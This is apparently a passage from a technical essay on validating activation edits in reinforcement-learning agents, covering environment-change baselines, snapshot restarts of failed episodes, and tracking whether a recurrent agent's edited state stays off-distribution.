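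Controls can rule out the possibility that any disturbance of a given size has the same result. But a control in a different direction may not activate a hidden pathway that the real edit does, so the effect could still depend on one.

### Changing the game instead of the network

Making the buzzsaws invisible provided a baseline for the CoinRun edit, and counting the failures caused by each object helped show that the edit was specific. Changing the environment in this way also provides a target for the activations. For example, the experimenter can remove the cheese, leave the mouse where it is, and compare the edited activations with those the network produces in the changed environment. This comparison replaces the check of whether the edited activations are typical of natural ones in general, and it needs no covariance matrix.

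If the two states match, the edit has reproduced the natural change at that layer. If only the behaviour matches, the edit may have worked through a different mechanism, since a mouse that can't find the cheese and a mouse pushed towards the corner can take the same path. The method doesn't apply to every edit. For example, removing an object from a Sokoban level wouldn't delete the agent's plan while leaving everything else the same.

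### Single decisions and whole episodes

Accurate single decisions don't guarantee a successful episode. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy that doesn't receive the position of the robot's own arm. On recorded demonstrations, its error per step was about the same as the full policy's (0.93 to 1.03 times), but when it controlled the robot, it often failed to grasp objects.

To find out why, the study restarted the simulation from exact snapshots of the failed episodes. The full policy recovered 94.4% of them from just before the grasp and 91.7% from the grasp itself, while the policy without arm position recovered 5.6%. The situations were therefore nearly always recoverable, and the missing input prevented the robot from recovering.

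The same method would work for an edited agent. If the edited Sokoban agent fails, the experimenter can restore an earlier position and let the unedited agent continue. If the unedited agent solves the level from there, the edited agent's later decisions caused the failure. If it can't, the edited agent may already have pushed a box into a corner. For a recurrent agent, the experimenter must also restore a hidden state, and has to choose between the edited state and a natural one.

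Neither single decisions nor whole episodes can reveal an off-distribution state, because natural and unnatural states can lead to the same actions.

### Following a recurrent agent's state

In a recurrent network, an edited state can become more or less unusual in the steps after the edit. The experimenter can track this by running an edited and an unedited copy of the network on the same sequence of observations, so that any difference comes from memory and not from the agents having moved to different squares. At each step, it is useful to measure how far the edited state is from the unedited state and from the range of natural states.

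| Distance to the unedited state | Distance to natural states | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| falls to zero | becomes ordinary | the edit has faded |
| stays large | becomes ordinary | the network has settled into a different natural state |
| stays large | stays large | the network is still in an unusual state |

Suppose a Sokoban agent plans to push a box right, with activations of 1 for "right" and 0 for "down", and the experimenter sets "down" to 1. The resulting state, (1, 1), is unusual if it persists, because the two directions normally suppress each other. If "down" suppresses "right", the network has switched to a new plan and its state is (0, 1), which is ordinary. But the distance from the unedited state has grown from 1 to 1.4, which on its own would suggest that the disturbance was getting worse.

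The natural states used for comparison should come from a similar point in the episode to the edit. If they came from the first move, for example, the Sokoban team's recomputed channels would look ordinary no matter how late in the level the edit took place.

If the state returns to normal before the agent makes the decision of interest, an abnormal value at that moment is unlikely to explain the decision. But the agent may have acted on the abnormal state earlier. To check this, the experimenter also has to let the edited agent act freely and see whether its first different action comes before or after the state returns to normal.
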